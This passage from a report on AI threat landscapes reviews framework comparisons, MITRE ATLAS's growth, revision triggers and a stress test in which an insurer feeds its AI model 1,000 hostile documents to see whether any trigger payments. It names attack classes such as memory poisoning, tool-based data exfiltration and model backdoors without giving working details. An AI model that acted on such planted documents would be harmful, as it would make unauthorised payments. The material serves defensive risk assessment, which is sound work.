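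Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking robust, because four language models failed to improve on their method of sorting incidents. This supports the sorting method, but it doesn't show that the experts are right. One of the two checked all 1,200 reference incidents alone. The labels he chose before seeing the models' consensus differed from it 75% of the time, but in the end he overruled it in only 46% of cases. The models may have corrected his mistakes or swayed his judgement, and a second reviewer would have helped to show which.

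Even a perfect general ranking wouldn't suit the insurer. Data and Model Poisoning is in the top five of OWASP's 2026 list, but the insurer doesn't train a model. The employee who changes the payment rules isn't on the list. The list is more useful at the end of the work, when the staff can go through it and ask why any item is missing from their landscape.

### How much the frameworks cover

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) measured how well 16 frameworks cover threats to systems in which several agents work together. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, which a certified specialist reviewed. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories and scored every framework on each item, using a three-point scale. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The weakest categories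 were non-determinism (an agent may act differently in the same situation), with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Both were below the minimum average of 2 that the researchers had expected.

The paper also reports that no framework covers the majority of any category, which seems to contradict the leading framework's 65.3%. One possible explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score, 1.96, divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then score 33%, and the leading framework's real coverage would be closer to 48%.

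The choice of threats also lowered the scores. Nguyen and colleagues told the AI to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, including in NIST's publications, so frameworks written for single systems were bound to score badly. The results may help someone who runs a dozen cooperating agents look for gaps, but they are weak evidence of how well ATLAS would serve an organization with one chatbot.

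Comparisons can also be out of date when they are published. In September 2025, MITRE added techniques to ATLAS for poisoning an agent's memory and for using an agent's tools to send out data. But in December, Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "No" for its coverage of multiple agents and tools. They may have required more than these techniques, or looked at an older edition.

Governance frameworks seem to overlap more. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) combines 154 obligations from the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 into 12 controls for transport systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) warns that such mappings can fail without anyone noticing, because the three documents differ in legal status, whom they govern and what they mean by risk. A safeguard that satisfies a voluntary framework may still fall short of the law, so the compliance part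 of a threat entry should cite the legal duty itself.

### The release history of ATLAS

A landscape that uses ATLAS can go out of date within months. The counts for October 2021 come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), those for September 2025 from MITRE's release notes, and those for November 2025 from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
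| October 2021 | 16 | 30 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 |

MITRE added 36 techniques in almost four years and another 18 in about two months. The July 2026 data file still has 16 tactics, but the techniques have kept changing. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with outside companies, whose latest phase ended with the April 2026 updates, helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and subtechniques and more than 20 case studies. ATT&CK, the older catalogue, grows much more slowly. Its main section had 203 techniques in October 2024 and 227 two years later, a 12% increase.

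ATLAS has grown partly because of new kinds of AI system and partly because of the number of people who contribute to it. For example, MITRE developed the agent techniques of September 2025 with the security company Zenity. The number of techniques is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks are taking place. Totals can also hide changes. ATLAS had 16 tactics in both October 2021 and July 2026, but only two of the tactics in the current file have a creation date before 2022.

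A draft note from March 2026 made the outdated claim that MITRE ATLAS leaves out lateral movement (an attacker's spread to other systems) and command and control (the orders sent to a compromised system). MITRE's data file dates the Command and Control tactic to 11 April 2024 and Lateral Movement to 27 October 2025. Anyone who relied on the note might have created duplicate headings for both. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by checking any claim that a framework lacks something against the framework's current data file.

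### When to revise

Four kinds of change should prompt a revision, and each affects different parts of the landscape.

| Change | What to check again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | The drawing, and the conditions and losses of related entries | The insurer raises its payment limit to €5,000 |
| A new model | Every test result that depends on the model | The supplier replaces the model behind the assistant |
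| A new class of observed attack | The lists of unproven and excluded threats | Someone finds a backdoor in a commercial model |
| A new legal duty | Compliance labels, fines and the cost of notification | A regulator shortens the deadline for reporting a leak |

A new tool is the easiest change to catch, because the insurer can forbid developers to connect one until someone has updated the drawing. Legal duties usually have a start date that the staff can put in a calendar. A supplier might change its model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice.

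After changing models, the insurer may need a larger test than before. Three of its 1,000 test documents led to a payment with the old model. If none do with the new model, the upper limit on the success rate is still about 0.3%, so the staff can't conclude that the new model is safer. They would need about 3,000 documents without a success to lower the limit to 0.1%.

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and most additions won't apply to any one system, so a new technique is not by itself a reason to revise the threat landscape. Someone at the insurer can read the changes each month and check whether each new technique would work anywhere on the drawing. A full review once or twice a year would catch slower changes, such as customers learning tricks from each other.

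### Keeping versions comparable

Frequent revision makes it harder to see trends. When MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, a company that counts incidents by tactic would have seen Defense Evasion fall to zero, though attackers had changed nothing.

The remedy is to label one year's incidents under both schemes. Suppose the company had 40 cases of Defense Evasion in 2025 and 50 cases under the two new tactics in 2026. If the 2025 cases split into 28 of Stealth and 12 of Defense Impairment, and the 2026 cases into 30 and 20, then attackers who switch off defences account for 8 of the 10 additional cases. Relabelling 40 incidents might take an afternoon, but an agency with thousands can't relabel them every month.

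MITRE's change lists are a good model for any landscape. They group items by whether they are new, changed, replaced by another item, or dropped without a replacement. MITRE's *Version History* also links to old editions of ATT&CK. The insurer could give each entry a permanent number, never reuse it, and record why an entry changed or was removed.

How often to revise a threat landscape depends on its readers. The head of claims has a decision to make, so her staff should correct an entry as soon as they know it is wrong, even if this spoils a chart. A national agency whose readers follow trends should correct its entries just as quickly but change its categories only once a year. If it waits longer, analysts will force new kinds of attack into old categories or put them under "other".

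The insurer can track its exposure better by repeating a test than by counting entries. If it sends the assistant the same 1,000 documents every year, it can compare the results, but attackers will meanwhile have found new wordings. It therefore also needs a second set that its staff update before each test, and it should estimate its losses from the results of that set.
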